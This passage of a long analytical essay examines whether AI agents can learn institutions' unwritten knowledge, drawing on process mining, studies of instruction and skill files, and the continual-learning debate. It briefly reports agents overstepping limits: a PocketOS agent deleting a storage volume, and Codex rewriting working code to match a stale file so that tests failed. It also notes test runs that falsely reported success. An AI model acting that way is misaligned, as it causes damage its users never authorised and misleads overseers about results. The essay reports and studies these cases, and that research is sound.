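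The two accounts conflict on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway didn't offer one. Abdelwahab writes that it did, but that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both companies had an interest in blaming someone else.

An engineer could rerun the incident on a harmless copy of the system. Some runs would add one sentence telling the agent what the token could delete, and others would give it a token that worked only for domains. If the sentence prevented the deletions, missing knowledge was an important cause. If the agent still tried to delete the volume, the main problem was its judgement.

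### Telling the explanations apart

These cases suggest investigating other failures by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the failure goes away.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing local knowledge | Supply the fact and nothing else | The failure stops, and capable outsiders also fail without the fact |
| Unreliability | Repeat the task unchanged | The agent succeeds on some attempts and fails on others |
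| Poor integration | Have a person carry out what the agent proposes | The proposal was right, but the agent couldn't act on it in the company's software |
| Permissions | Widen or narrow the agent's access | Blocked work gets done, or mistakes stop causing damage |
| Weak incentives | Reward staff for good results with the tool | Staff use the same tool more and get more from it |
| Slow change in the firm | Add capacity where work is piling up, and wait | Tasks were already faster, and profits follow later |

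More than one explanation can be right, as at PocketOS. To distinguish absent knowledge from the other causes of failure in simulated companies, such as not finding a record, someone using the first test must also check whether the agent could have opened a record containing the fact.

A rerun with the missing fact supplied also needs a comparison, because an unreliable agent will sometimes succeed on a second attempt anyway. Suppose a company reruns 100 failed tasks under three conditions. In this invented example, 30 succeed with no changes, 38 succeed with a note about as long as the fact that tells the agent to be careful, and 75 succeed with the fact itself. The fact accounts for about 37 of those 75 successes. Without the other two reruns, the company would have attributed all 75 failures to missing knowledge.

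## Searching the digital record for what nobody wrote down

Office work leaves a digital record of emails, tickets, edits, approvals and call transcripts. People create most of these records just to get their work done, but the records may also show how the office works, as the recorded sales call did in the question about Dovewood's service credit. If this happens often, much of what staff regard as unwritten is already on file.

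Avini and Trez (2026) make this case strongly in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, arguing that most of what makes a firm effective is tacit and sits in chat threads, voice notes, fragments of meetings and the margins of documents. Their position paper proposes a system for capturing this knowledge but does not test the claim, and Avini is affiliated with a company. They also include the gap between what a customer database records and what actually happened, but the missing information may not be recorded anywhere else either.

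### From traces to a rule

Recovering a rule from these records takes four steps. As an example with invented figures, suppose someone wants to know which record EDD staff trust when the two benefit systems conflict.

1. **Collect the traces.** Export 300 closed claims on which the systems disagreed, with the edits and staff messages from the same weeks.
2. **Link them to people and cases.** A message that reads "use the other one for these" is worthless until someone connects "these" to particular claims and the sender to a job. Claim numbers, names and times usually provide the connection.
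3. **Infer the rule.** Compare each final payment with the two records. Perhaps staff followed the older system in 117 of 120 claims from self-employed people, and the newer one in 174 of the other 180.
4. **Check it.** Use the rule to predict the outcome of claims that played no part in step 3, and show it to an experienced processor along with the nine exceptions.

A rule that correctly predicts how new claims are handled is shown only to describe what staff do. They may all be making the same mistake, or they may have changed their practice last month. A claims processor can point out either problem in a minute, and reacting to a stated rule is easier than producing one from nothing.

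### The path an invoice really takes

Process mining software does much of this for routine procedures. It needs an event log, a table in which each line gives a case, an activity, a time and usually a person. The invented log below covers two purchases at a company whose official procedure is to record the invoice only after the goods arrive.

| Case | Date | Activity | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March | Create order | Buyer 1 |
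| A | 10 March | Record goods receipt | Warehouse |
| A | 12 March | Record invoice | Clerk 1 |
| A | 20 March | Pay invoice | System |
| B | 4 March, 9:05 | Record invoice | Clerk 2 |
| B | 4 March, 9:40 | Create order | Buyer 2 |
| B | 4 March, 9:42 | Record goods receipt | Buyer 2 |
| B | 5 March | Pay invoice | System |

The software sorts the events by case and time and compares the sequences. Case A follows the official path. In case B the invoice came first, and Buyer 2 then created the order and confirmed the delivery within two minutes. Someone probably bought the goods by phone and filled in the paperwork afterwards. If 38 of 40 purchases from one printing firm follow the same sequence as case B, the log contains evidence of an unwritten practice.

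One way to catch such cases is to write the official rules in a form that a program can check. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) uses rules such as Precedence(a, b), which means b may happen only after a. It takes the rules from standard diagrams of business processes and matches them to a company's own labels by similarity of meaning, so a rule about "receive invoice" can apply to an event called "receive bill". Case B violates Precedence(record goods receipt, record invoice).

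Software can also work out the usual path with no official rules to start from. A common measure of whether activity b normally follows activity a is

dependency(a, b) = (N(a, b) − N(b, a)) ÷ (N(a, b) + N(b, a) + 1)

where N(a, b) is the number of times that b comes directly after a. If invoices come directly after goods receipts 95 times and the reverse happens 3 times, the score is 92 ÷ 99, or 0.93. In one analysis of a real log, Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling*, looked only at links that scored at least 0.9. With that cut-off, a diagram of the invented company would show the official order and omit the three exceptions, which may be exactly what a newcomer needs to hear about. An analyst has to look for them separately.

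The real log came from a contest run by ICPM (2019), a conference on process mining. It covers purchases by a large paint company based in the Netherlands, with 251,734 order items, almost 1.6 million events and 627 users, 20 of them automated. The company described roughly four official purchasing flows, but Gutermuth and colleagues counted 11,973 different sequences of events in the log.

Most of those sequences do not reflect unwritten rules. A year's rent, for example, is one order item with twelve receipts and twelve invoices, so it produces a sequence of its own. Other orders began before the period the data cover or were still open when it ended. Some entries are wrong, such as an event dated 1948 and another dated more than a year after the log was published.

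Departures from the official process can still be very informative. *Challenges of Anomaly Detection in the Object-Centric Setting* (2024) describes a purchasing process in which staff often skipped every approval step, waited for the supplier's invoice and only then created the order. Staff also edited purchase requests after managers had approved them, so that the amounts matched a larger order. According to the paper, they had deliberately shown the managers a lower figure. The log therefore contains knowledge of how to get money out of a company, which no employee would put in a manual. But the log gives only the order of events, so the motive is the analysts' interpretation.

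An agent that learns from such a log also has to decide which departures to copy. *Business Process Deviance Mining* (Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) counts cases as deviant if they break rules, miss targets or turn out better than expected. *Detecting Undesired Process Behavior by Means of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) used a language model to look for undesired steps in part of the paint company's log. The analysis treats deleting an order item as undesired because it gets in the way of completing the order, but a buyer who deletes a duplicate has done nothing wrong. Nobody knows the true deviations in that log, so the researchers could only judge the model's answers by whether they seemed sensible.

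### Rules between pieces of software

Code allows a stricter check, because a program either works or doesn't. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, studied coding agents on tasks from specialised projects. In one task, the agent had to write a function (a piece of a program that does one job) to set up a system that finds relevant documents for a language model. The agent's version ran without errors but failed every test, because it broke two rules the project had never stated.

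- The project puts each user's question into a standard wording before converting it into numbers for comparison. The documents need the same wording for the numbers to match, and the agent left it out.
- The function has to register its language model in a shared directory, where other parts of the program look for it. The agent handed the model straight to the document system. The other parts found nothing registered and quietly used a default model.

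The agent could read all the code that its function relied on. The need to register the model comes from other code, which uses the directory but which the function never calls. Because nothing crashed, the agent had no reason to look further, and its logged reasoning contains no sign that it suspected a gap. Jiang and colleagues also had an agent explore the project and summarise what it learned. Adding these summaries to the code improved results by a relative 4.8%.

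They describe this kind of knowledge as existing only in developers' minds, which is too strong. The code that looks up the model is in the project, so anyone who read it could have worked out the rule. The rule was a hidden fact, like the ones in *Era by Eon*.

Their method recovers such facts through practice:

1. The software removes the body of a working function elsewhere in the project, and the agent rewrites it from a description.
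2. A program runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent has up to three rounds of revision, and if it still fails it sees the original.
3. The agent writes a note on the rule that explains the difference, with the situation it applies to, the evidence and a confidence score.
4. The software attaches the note to that function and to connected functions it affects. When an agent later opens any of them, the note appears without a search.

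The practice functions were different from the test functions. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 32.1% of the tasks with the notes and 19.1% without them, while the best competing approach passed 27.5%. Those percentages work out to 42, 25 and 36 of the 131 tasks.

When the researchers skipped the practice and extracted rules directly from the source code, keeping the rest of the method, the agent passed 36 tasks. So 11 of the 17 extra tasks came without practice. Jiang and colleagues say the loss of the other six confirms that reading code cannot recover tacit knowledge. But their figures fit at least as well with the view that reading recovers a good part of it, provided the agent gets the notes at the right moment. The gain also varied a lot between models. GPT-5.5 went from 21 tasks to 56, and Qwen3.6-Plus only from 34 to 36.

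The method also needs correct answers to check against. The original function supplies these for any input, which an office rarely has a way to do. An office can test an agent on an old claim by hiding the outcome, but it can't find out what staff would have done if the applicant had been self-employed.

### Explaining experts to themselves

Human judgement leaves examples to study, though there is no original code to compare with. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied 700 online conversations in which a child made a mistake in mathematics. Earlier researchers had asked expert teachers how they would have replied to each mistake, and had turned interviews with four experts into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with replies from both novices and experts, and asked it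 to set out the experts' thinking as steps.

They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave them one of several guides or none, and had them reply to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. Those with the guide from the interviews scored 0.43 points below, and with the model's guide the difference disappeared. Novices with the model's guide scored 0.52 points higher than those with the experts' own, a statistically significant difference.

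The advantage of teaching novices from the experts' behaviour rather than the experts' explanations was almost entirely in caring, and the two guides did not differ significantly on usefulness. The first step in the model's guide is to acknowledge the student's effort, which anyone can do straight away, while the experts' guide includes encouragement as one of ten possible strategies. The model may therefore have written a handier guide without capturing deeper knowledge, in which case the result would not directly support Polanyi.

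Another result supports this. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, they scored as high overall with a college's general web page of tips for tutors as with the guide from the conversations, though the guide did better on usefulness. Using a model to score the replies is probably a smaller problem, since eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of them in a similar order (correlation 0.71).

The experts also wrote their replies for researchers, so the replies were not records of ordinary work. A good reply to a child who has multiplied wrongly is good in any school, so although the experiment concerns tacit knowledge, hardly any of that knowledge is specific to one institution.

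### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI has an agent that depends on local knowledge. Employees ask it questions about the company's data in ordinary language, and it writes and runs the database queries. VentureBeat reports that two engineers built it in three months and that thousands of employees use it every day. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) explain in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* that people needed help because the company had 70,000 datasets, many of them nearly alike. Some tables include logged-out users and others don't, and one employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out which to use.

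Much of what the agent needs to know comes from by-products of other work. Old queries show which tables analysts usually combine, and the code that builds a table shows what that table leaves out. Slack messages and documents help it learn about events. For example, when someone asked why the use of connectors had dipped in December, the agent answered that a logging fault since 13 November had caused an undercount.

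By-products were not enough, so experts write descriptions of tables, with caveats that are hard to infer from past queries. The agent also saves corrections, which the engineers say cover things it could hardly have worked out from its other sources. For example, it had to match an exact piece of text defined elsewhere in the company's systems to find the data for one experiment, and it didn't know this until the rule was in its memory. On another question, the agent took 82 seconds with its saved notes and was still working after 22 minutes without them.

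Xu, Suresh and Tang test the agent against questions with known answers but publish no accuracy figures, and OpenAI sells the models and tools the agent runs on. Heavy daily use suggests that employees find the agent helpful, but it doesn't show how often a wrong number ends up in someone's report.

### What never reaches the record

Some knowledge leaves almost no trace. Two managers may settle a dispute on the way to lunch, and the record will show only that a blocked request went through at two o'clock. Software may also limit the reasons people can record to a fixed list. A clerk who rejects an application because the address has appeared in earlier frauds might have to choose "incomplete information", and anyone who learns from those records will learn the wrong reason.

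People rarely send messages about things that everyone in the office knows. An agent may still infer some of these things from records of what people do. If a director has approved nothing on a Friday for two years, the approval dates will show that pattern. But a rule that nobody has ever had reason to break or mention leaves no such pattern.

People also keep some things out of writing on purpose. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) point out that written rules cover what to do but seldom record the cases in which doing it went wrong. In their example, a policy requires staff to show an upset customer empathy before discussing a solution, but repeated sympathy makes things worse with a customer who only wants to know the amount of a refund. Experienced employees remember such cases but may not write them down if they think that talking about failures is unwise. Li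 and Zhao warn that lasting records with names attached make people less candid. They base this on earlier research about silence in organisations and have not measured it themselves.

A company that starts to rely on its messages may make them less useful, because employees who know that an agent reads the channel can phone instead, or word their messages to look good later. Messages written before anyone expected this are franker but also the most likely to be out of date.

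Knowledge that a group holds is harder to classify. If three colleagues have each mentioned the part of a procedure they know, an agent that reads all their messages could piece together the whole procedure, which none of them knows in full. But a shared sense of what is acceptable may exist only in how people react to one another, and a small committee that mostly meets in person leaves little record of those reactions.

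The paint company's log is particularly limited as evidence of who holds power, because it leaves out the approval of orders and invoices and sometimes leaves the user field empty. The company's own systems presumably record the approvals, but an approval shows only who clicked the button, and someone else's opinion may have decided the matter.

### Who may read it

An agent cannot use facts in files it isn't allowed to open. OpenAI's data agent has the same permissions as the person asking, so when a junior analyst uses it, it can see only what the analyst can see. This is sensible security, but it leaves the agent in much the same position as a newcomer, without access to the directors' messages or the personnel files.

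The law also restricts the employer. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a lawful basis to process its employees' personal data and can't freely reuse data collected for another purpose. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say over technical systems that monitor staff. Avini and Trez, whose system was first used in a Brazilian hospital, treat data protection law as a reason to run models on an institution's own computers.

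Employers could also add to the records that work normally produces by logging what staff open, type and click. In case B, the log might show that Buyer 2 had the printer's price list open before the invoice arrived. It still wouldn't show the reason for skipping the approval, and logging would make staff much more careful about what they type.

Companies can also give or sell their old records to others. PharmaCo exists because a real firm donated its files, and a firm that closes down could sell its messages to an AI developer. A model could learn from those messages how people chase a late payment or persuade a colleague. It would learn little about the customers and workarounds of any firm still in business, so such sales would mostly teach models general office skills.

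### How much of the premise is left

The premise that the necessary knowledge is unwritten looks weakest for work done in software with quickly visible outcomes, such as coding, purchasing and support chats. Agents can already recover some of the unstated rules in such work, though they miss many. The premise is much stronger for knowledge of why someone allowed an exception, who really decides, and what people avoid putting in writing. This knowledge matters more to someone seeking power than to someone processing invoices, although the padded purchase orders show that records can also reveal how to get round a manager.

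None of these researchers began with a list of what one office's veterans know, so their results don't show what share of that knowledge the record contains. An office could find out by asking experienced staff to note, for a few months, each time they relied on something that isn't in the manual. An agent with access to the office's files, but not to the notes, would then try to recover each item. The notes would miss whatever staff can't put into words, so the office could also have the agent decide old cases with the outcomes hidden, and ask the veterans to explain the ones it got wrong.

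## Writing knowledge down and redesigning work for agents

An agent has less to piece together from old records if an institution writes down how it works, or changes the work so that newcomers need to know less. Companies tried to write down expert knowledge for machines long before language models existed.

### Getting rules out of experts

In the 1980s many companies invested in expert systems, programs that applied an expert's knowledge, written as a long list of if–then rules. A knowledge engineer interviewed the expert, turned the answers into rules, ran the rules on real cases and showed the expert the mistakes. The expert explained what was missing, and the engineer added more rules.

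This was slow. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the field, was already calling acquiring knowledge its bottleneck in 1977. Experts often couldn't explain their judgements, as Polanyi would have expected, and the rules they did supply needed constant upkeep. XCON, a successful system at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out which parts each customer's order needed. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that about half of its roughly 6,200 rules changed every year.

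Language models make part of this easier because they can follow a roughly worded note and fill the gaps from general knowledge, whereas an expert system could do only what its rules covered. A buyer can write "ring the warehouse before promising a date" without defining any of those words. Someone still has to write the note and keep it current.

### Nonaka's bread machine

The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka thought companies could routinely turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), he and Hirotaka Takeuchi describe a cycle in which people pick up tacit knowledge by working together, put it into words, combine it with other written knowledge and absorb the result through practice. Their best-known example is a home bread machine made by Matsushita, which baked badly during development. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with the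 head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then added ribs inside the machine to imitate the twisting.

Haridimos Tsoukas objected that Nonaka had misread Polanyi, for whom tacit knowledge is not merely knowledge that nobody has yet put into words. Stephen Gourlay argued that the evidence for the cycle had simpler explanations. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins examined the bread machine and argued that the baker's knowledge had never moved into it. The machine depends on its owner to measure the ingredients and judge whether the loaf is good enough.

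These objections weaken Nonaka's theory more than the practice. Matsushita's engineers found another way to make an acceptable loaf and left the rest of the work to people. An employer who wants claims paid correctly may not care whether an agent has a claims processor's knowledge or only a good substitute.

### What institutions prepare for agents now

Institutions currently have five main ways to make their work easier for agents. All of them can go stale.

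| Method | Who writes it | How it goes stale | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file for a code repository | The project's developers, often with an agent's help | The code changes and the file doesn't | Commands fail, or new code follows an old convention |
| Skill file for one kind of task | Someone who knows the task, or a software supplier | The procedure or the tool changes | The agent carries out steps that no longer work |
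| Shared definition of a business term | Usually a data or finance team | A department starts counting differently | Two reports give different totals |
| Standard tool interface | The maker of the software | A command changes but its description doesn't | Calls fail, or have an effect nobody expected |
| Redesigned process | Managers, ideally with the staff who do the work | New kinds of cases arrive | Exceptions pile up and staff invent workarounds |

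### Instruction files

Coding agents read an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. It might contain the command that runs the tests or the format for describing a change. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found that a typical project's instructions are about 800 words long, and that 74% of the directives give no reason, as counted by a language model. An agent will find it harder to tell when a rule no longer applies if the rule doesn't include a reason.

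The evidence that these files help is weak. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and on 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Each agent attempted the tasks both without a file and with one generated by an agent. For the 138 tasks, it was also tested with the developers' own file.

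Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised the cost per task by 20–23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. When the file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. But overviews of a project's layout didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner, presumably because they could find it by searching.

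This experiment may understate the value of local knowledge. The researchers gave the agents a detailed specification of each task and designed the tests to accept any correct solution. An agent that ignored the project's conventions could therefore pass, even if a maintainer would have rejected its code.

Added instructions also can't help much when the agent's problem is skill. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared two agents with and without project instructions in 288 runs on up to 17 tasks and found no clear effect on success, though the study was too small to detect a modest one. Khatri then examined failures that came close to passing. In one, the agent was supposed to write code that renewed a login token ahead of time, but its code reacted only after something went wrong. Khatri classes this as a poor design choice, not a missing fact. One line of advice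 might still have prevented it, but the project's real instruction file didn't fix it.

The notes in *PRAXIS* may have helped more than a general file does because they recorded rules that weren't obvious from the code and appeared only where those rules applied.

### When the file is wrong

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites research on 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed since they were first saved. Popular open projects maintain their files better. Zarzycki found that 81.8% had edited their instructions at least once, though an edit doesn't mean that every line is current.

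Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which an outdated instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, had to add a feature to each project. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly obeyed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

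Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the code when it disagreed with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. However, in these projects the documentation was always the outdated source. If a team has just adopted a new convention, its documentation may be correct while thousands of lines of code still follow the old convention, and the same instruction would lead agents to follow the old one too.

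A stale line can also waste effort without anyone noticing. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real examples in 732 runs. One project's file gave a test command for a folder that had since moved, and agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but because the agents had shortened its output, the computer often reported success. Agents usually noticed and found the right folder, so they fixed the bugs about as often as with a correct file, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra tool calls per run. No agent corrected the file, so the next one would have to find the folder again.

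*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each instruction an owner, a reason for existing and an event that triggers a review. Naming an owner makes someone responsible for upkeep, which evidently no one is in many companies.

### Skill files

A skill file holds instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts or templates. The agent sees a short description of each file and loads the full text only when it seems relevant, so a company can keep hundreds of skill files without filling the model's context.

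*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these files help. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, office work and natural science, and each task comes with skill files that people had selected. The researchers ran 18 combinations of a model and the software around it on each task, three times with the files and three times without. The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 12.6 in office work.

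An employer should probably expect a smaller gain. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain. Many of the files also fit their tasks closely. In one task, the agent has to find days on which rivers flooded. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the task's three files explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days. Li and colleagues say they screened out files that gave away answers, so the two teams disagree about how much help is fair.

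Liu and colleagues tested agents under more realistic conditions on 84 of the benchmark's tasks. They collected about 34,000 public skill files and had the agents search through them. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Files available | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The task's own files, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| The task's own files, with loading left to the agent | 51.2% |
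| The same files mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the whole collection, including the task's own files | 40.1% |
| The same search without the task's own files | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Most of the benefit disappeared when the agent had to find suitable advice for itself. Two weaker models did slightly worse with files from the last search than with none, perhaps because they followed advice that didn't fit. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, so these percentages shouldn't be compared directly with Li and colleagues' results.

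Agents may also do worse when they have too much to read. In *SkillsBench*, scores rose by 18 or 19 points on tasks with one to three skill files, but by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. The longest, most comprehensive files brought almost no gain. These comparisons are between different tasks, and the ones that need a lot of documentation may simply be harder. Some files also hurt performance by prescribing an elaborate method when the agent's usual one would have worked.

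Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skill files before each task. Success fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no files, whereas the selected files raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points for the same agents. Some agents never opened the files they had written, some spent so much effort writing that they had too little left for the task, and some files contained errors presented as fact. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skill files, reports a drop of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

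Agents may still be able to write useful notes about a workplace. In *SkillsBench*, they wrote the files before they had tried the task, so they had no experience to record. The selected files came from public repositories or their contributors' earlier work, so they contain mostly general professional knowledge. *SkillsBench* is good evidence that agents can use written procedures, but it hardly tests whether an institution can write down its own.

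*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 skill files that hold Yahoo's own procedures. In a survey, 67 engineers said the files saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. That figure may not be reliable, because Bakal works at Yahoo and METR's first trial showed how wrong self-reported estimates can be.

### Definitions, interfaces and redesigned work

A shared definition specifies what a term like "revenue" means, for instance whether a sale counts when the customer signs or pays. It gives the formula and the tables to use, so that every report and agent can apply it the same way.

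In 2023, Juan Sequeda, Dean Allemang and Bryon Jacob tested whether defined business terms helped GPT-4 answer questions about an insurance database. It answered 16% correctly from the database alone and 54% when the researchers presented the same data as a network of defined terms. They worked for a company that sells such networks, and current models may need them less. Agreeing on a definition can be harder than writing it down, because a sales director may prefer the one that makes the department look better.

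Standard tool interfaces remove the need to know a program's menus and quirks. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. The maker of a program describes its functions once, and any compatible agent can use the program. Bakal points out that these descriptions cover which tools exist and how to call them, but not when to use them or why a company prefers one to another. The agent at PocketOS, for example, could send its command but lacked information about what the command would affect.

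The most thorough change is to redesign the work so that nobody needs the local knowledge. Michael Hammer's *Reengineering Work* (1990) gives an example from Ford, where clerks compared each supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery record, and spent much of their time on cases where these didn't match. Ford got rid of the invoice. Instead, a worker at the loading dock checked the delivery against the order in a database and sent it back if they differed. If they matched, the computer arranged payment. Hammer reports that the clerks' department needed 75% fewer people. Mismatched invoices became so rare that knowing how to resolve them was of little use.

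Hammer advised companies on such changes for a living, and Ford was a prominent success story. He and James Champy later estimated that 50–70% of companies that tried something similar didn't get the dramatic results they wanted.

### What written rules leave out

All these methods increase what Scott calls legibility, the degree to which someone with no experience of an institution can understand how it works. *Seeing Like a State* is largely about governments that pursued legibility and destroyed practical knowledge their plans depended on. In the 1970s, Tanzania moved millions of people into planned villages, where officials could count and supervise them more easily. But farmers lost the fields whose soils they knew, and the plan had nothing to replace that knowledge.

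A company could make a similar mistake by writing down the normal procedure and dismissing the veterans before it learns how many cases the procedure doesn't cover. Unlike the Tanzanian villagers, it can run the old and new systems side by side and go back if the new one fails. This works only while people who know the old system remain. If agents take over the ordinary cases, junior staff may never learn enough to notice when a skill file is wrong.

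Work-to-rule strikes are another sign that written procedures are incomplete. Staff do exactly what the rules require and nothing more, and work slows drastically. Scott describes a dispute at Caterpillar, the heavy machinery maker, in which workers went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing these were slower than the methods they had worked out themselves.

The strikes show that the existing rules were not enough, but better ones may be possible. Caterpillar's workers could presumably have described many of their faster methods. Strikers also want the work to fail, so they don't use common sense to fill gaps in the rules, whereas an agent might. Xu and Wu's results make this less reassuring, because an agent that reports a conflict and then obeys the outdated file is acting much like a worker who follows the rules to the letter.

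Li and Zhao suggest that for each rule, staff also record a case where following it went wrong and what made that case different. An agent could then check for that difference before it acts, and ask a person if it can't find out. They haven't tested whether this improves an agent's decisions, and records of past failures can't cover the first case of a new kind.

Experts may also refuse to help. The sociologist Michel Crozier found in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) that maintenance workers in French state tobacco factories kept their knowledge of the machines to themselves. Written repair instructions had disappeared from the factories, so when a machine broke down, everyone else had to wait for the maintenance workers. This dependence gave them far more power than their rank suggested. Someone who expects an agent to replace them has a similar reason to leave things out of a skill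 file, and it is hard to tell from the file whether they have.

Employers can offer such people money, job security or control over the agents that use their knowledge. They may not need everyone's cooperation, because one colleague out of twenty may be willing to talk, and old records may fill in some of what's missing. The support company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied didn't need its best workers to explain anything, because it already had records of their chats. Experts are in a stronger position when few others know what they know and little of it is written down.

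### An institution that is easier to read

An institution that redesigns its work for agents is no longer protected by being hard for outsiders to understand. An intruder's agent could learn how to get a refund approved from the same skill file that the company's own agent uses. Newcomers no longer need long experience to learn whatever the institution has written down correctly, even if AI doesn't improve. Access controls and limits on who may authorise an action still work, but unlike obscurity, they require deliberate maintenance.

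Software has gone furthest in writing knowledge down for agents. Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular, active code repositories in October 2026 and found instruction files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites an estimate that 22–29% of 128,000 projects use coding agents. Li and colleagues counted about two million published skill files, some of them duplicates. In one large marketplace, business was the second most common category, with 17% of the labels. But skill files are easy to publish, and the count doesn't show how many institutions use them.

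Finance and health care have standardised how they exchange data more than how people make decisions. EU law requires banks to let licensed outside firms access customers' payment accounts, and American rules require certified health-record software to offer a standard interface for patient data. Neither would show an agent how a loan committee treats a borderline applicant or which consultant will see an urgent patient today.

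Most respondents to McKinsey's survey, across industries, did not report that their firms had fundamentally redesigned work. Government offices and courts increasingly accept forms and filings online, which helps agents submit applications and motions but does little to reveal the routines of front-line officials or the bargains that courtroom regulars expect from one another.

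## Testing whether agents learn on the job

If nobody has written down how an office works, an agent has to learn it on the job, as people do. The last premise of the sceptical argument is that current AI can't learn this way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known case for this in June 2025. Patel (2025) argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence.

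Patel spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten and found no way to help them improve as an employee would. He could only keep rewriting the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next, who has to play using only those notes.

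He accepts that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few suggestions are bad, but they improve once he rewrites a paragraph and shows it the result. The model loses that understanding of his style when the session ends. Software can compress a long session into a summary but may leave out something important. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it.

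Playing the saxophone is a bodily skill, so it is a poor comparison for most office work. Patel's human editors are a better comparison, since they learned what his audience likes by noticing many small things. His essay example also suggests that the model could learn his style from very little text but had trouble retaining it.

### The replies to Patel

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests simple fixes for some of these problems. Patel could start each session with a collection of his edited paragraphs, and the reason for an improvement could go in a code comment, where the agent would see it before undoing the change. Mowshowitz also points out that employers invest far more in training people than Patel had invested in his tools, and that some employees aren't profitable for years. But he is describing what he thinks a capable team could build, and he admits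 that he doesn't know whether the code comments work yet.

Patel thought reinforcement learning, a type of training that adjusts a model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely, would need specially built exercises for each part of a job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Patel's essay that people probably learn at work in a similar way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree. He also thought agents usually failed at useful work for other reasons, such as getting confused.

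They disagreed less about dates than this might suggest. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Greenblatt expected dramatic change from AI at around the same time. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet that this kind of learning would come before 2032.

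### What changes when an agent learns

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on series of related assignments, describes learning with a single formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the agent stores outside them, e is its latest experience, including any feedback, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. If the weights are fixed, only s changes. Patel complains that changes in s aren't enough.

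The simplest way for an agent to remember past work is to keep a complete record of it in the model's context for as long as it fits. This avoids having to decide what matters, but a long record takes more computation to process. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research team Seed, compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks. One version's context could hold a million tokens (short pieces of text) and the other's 200,000. The first scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though both could also save files.

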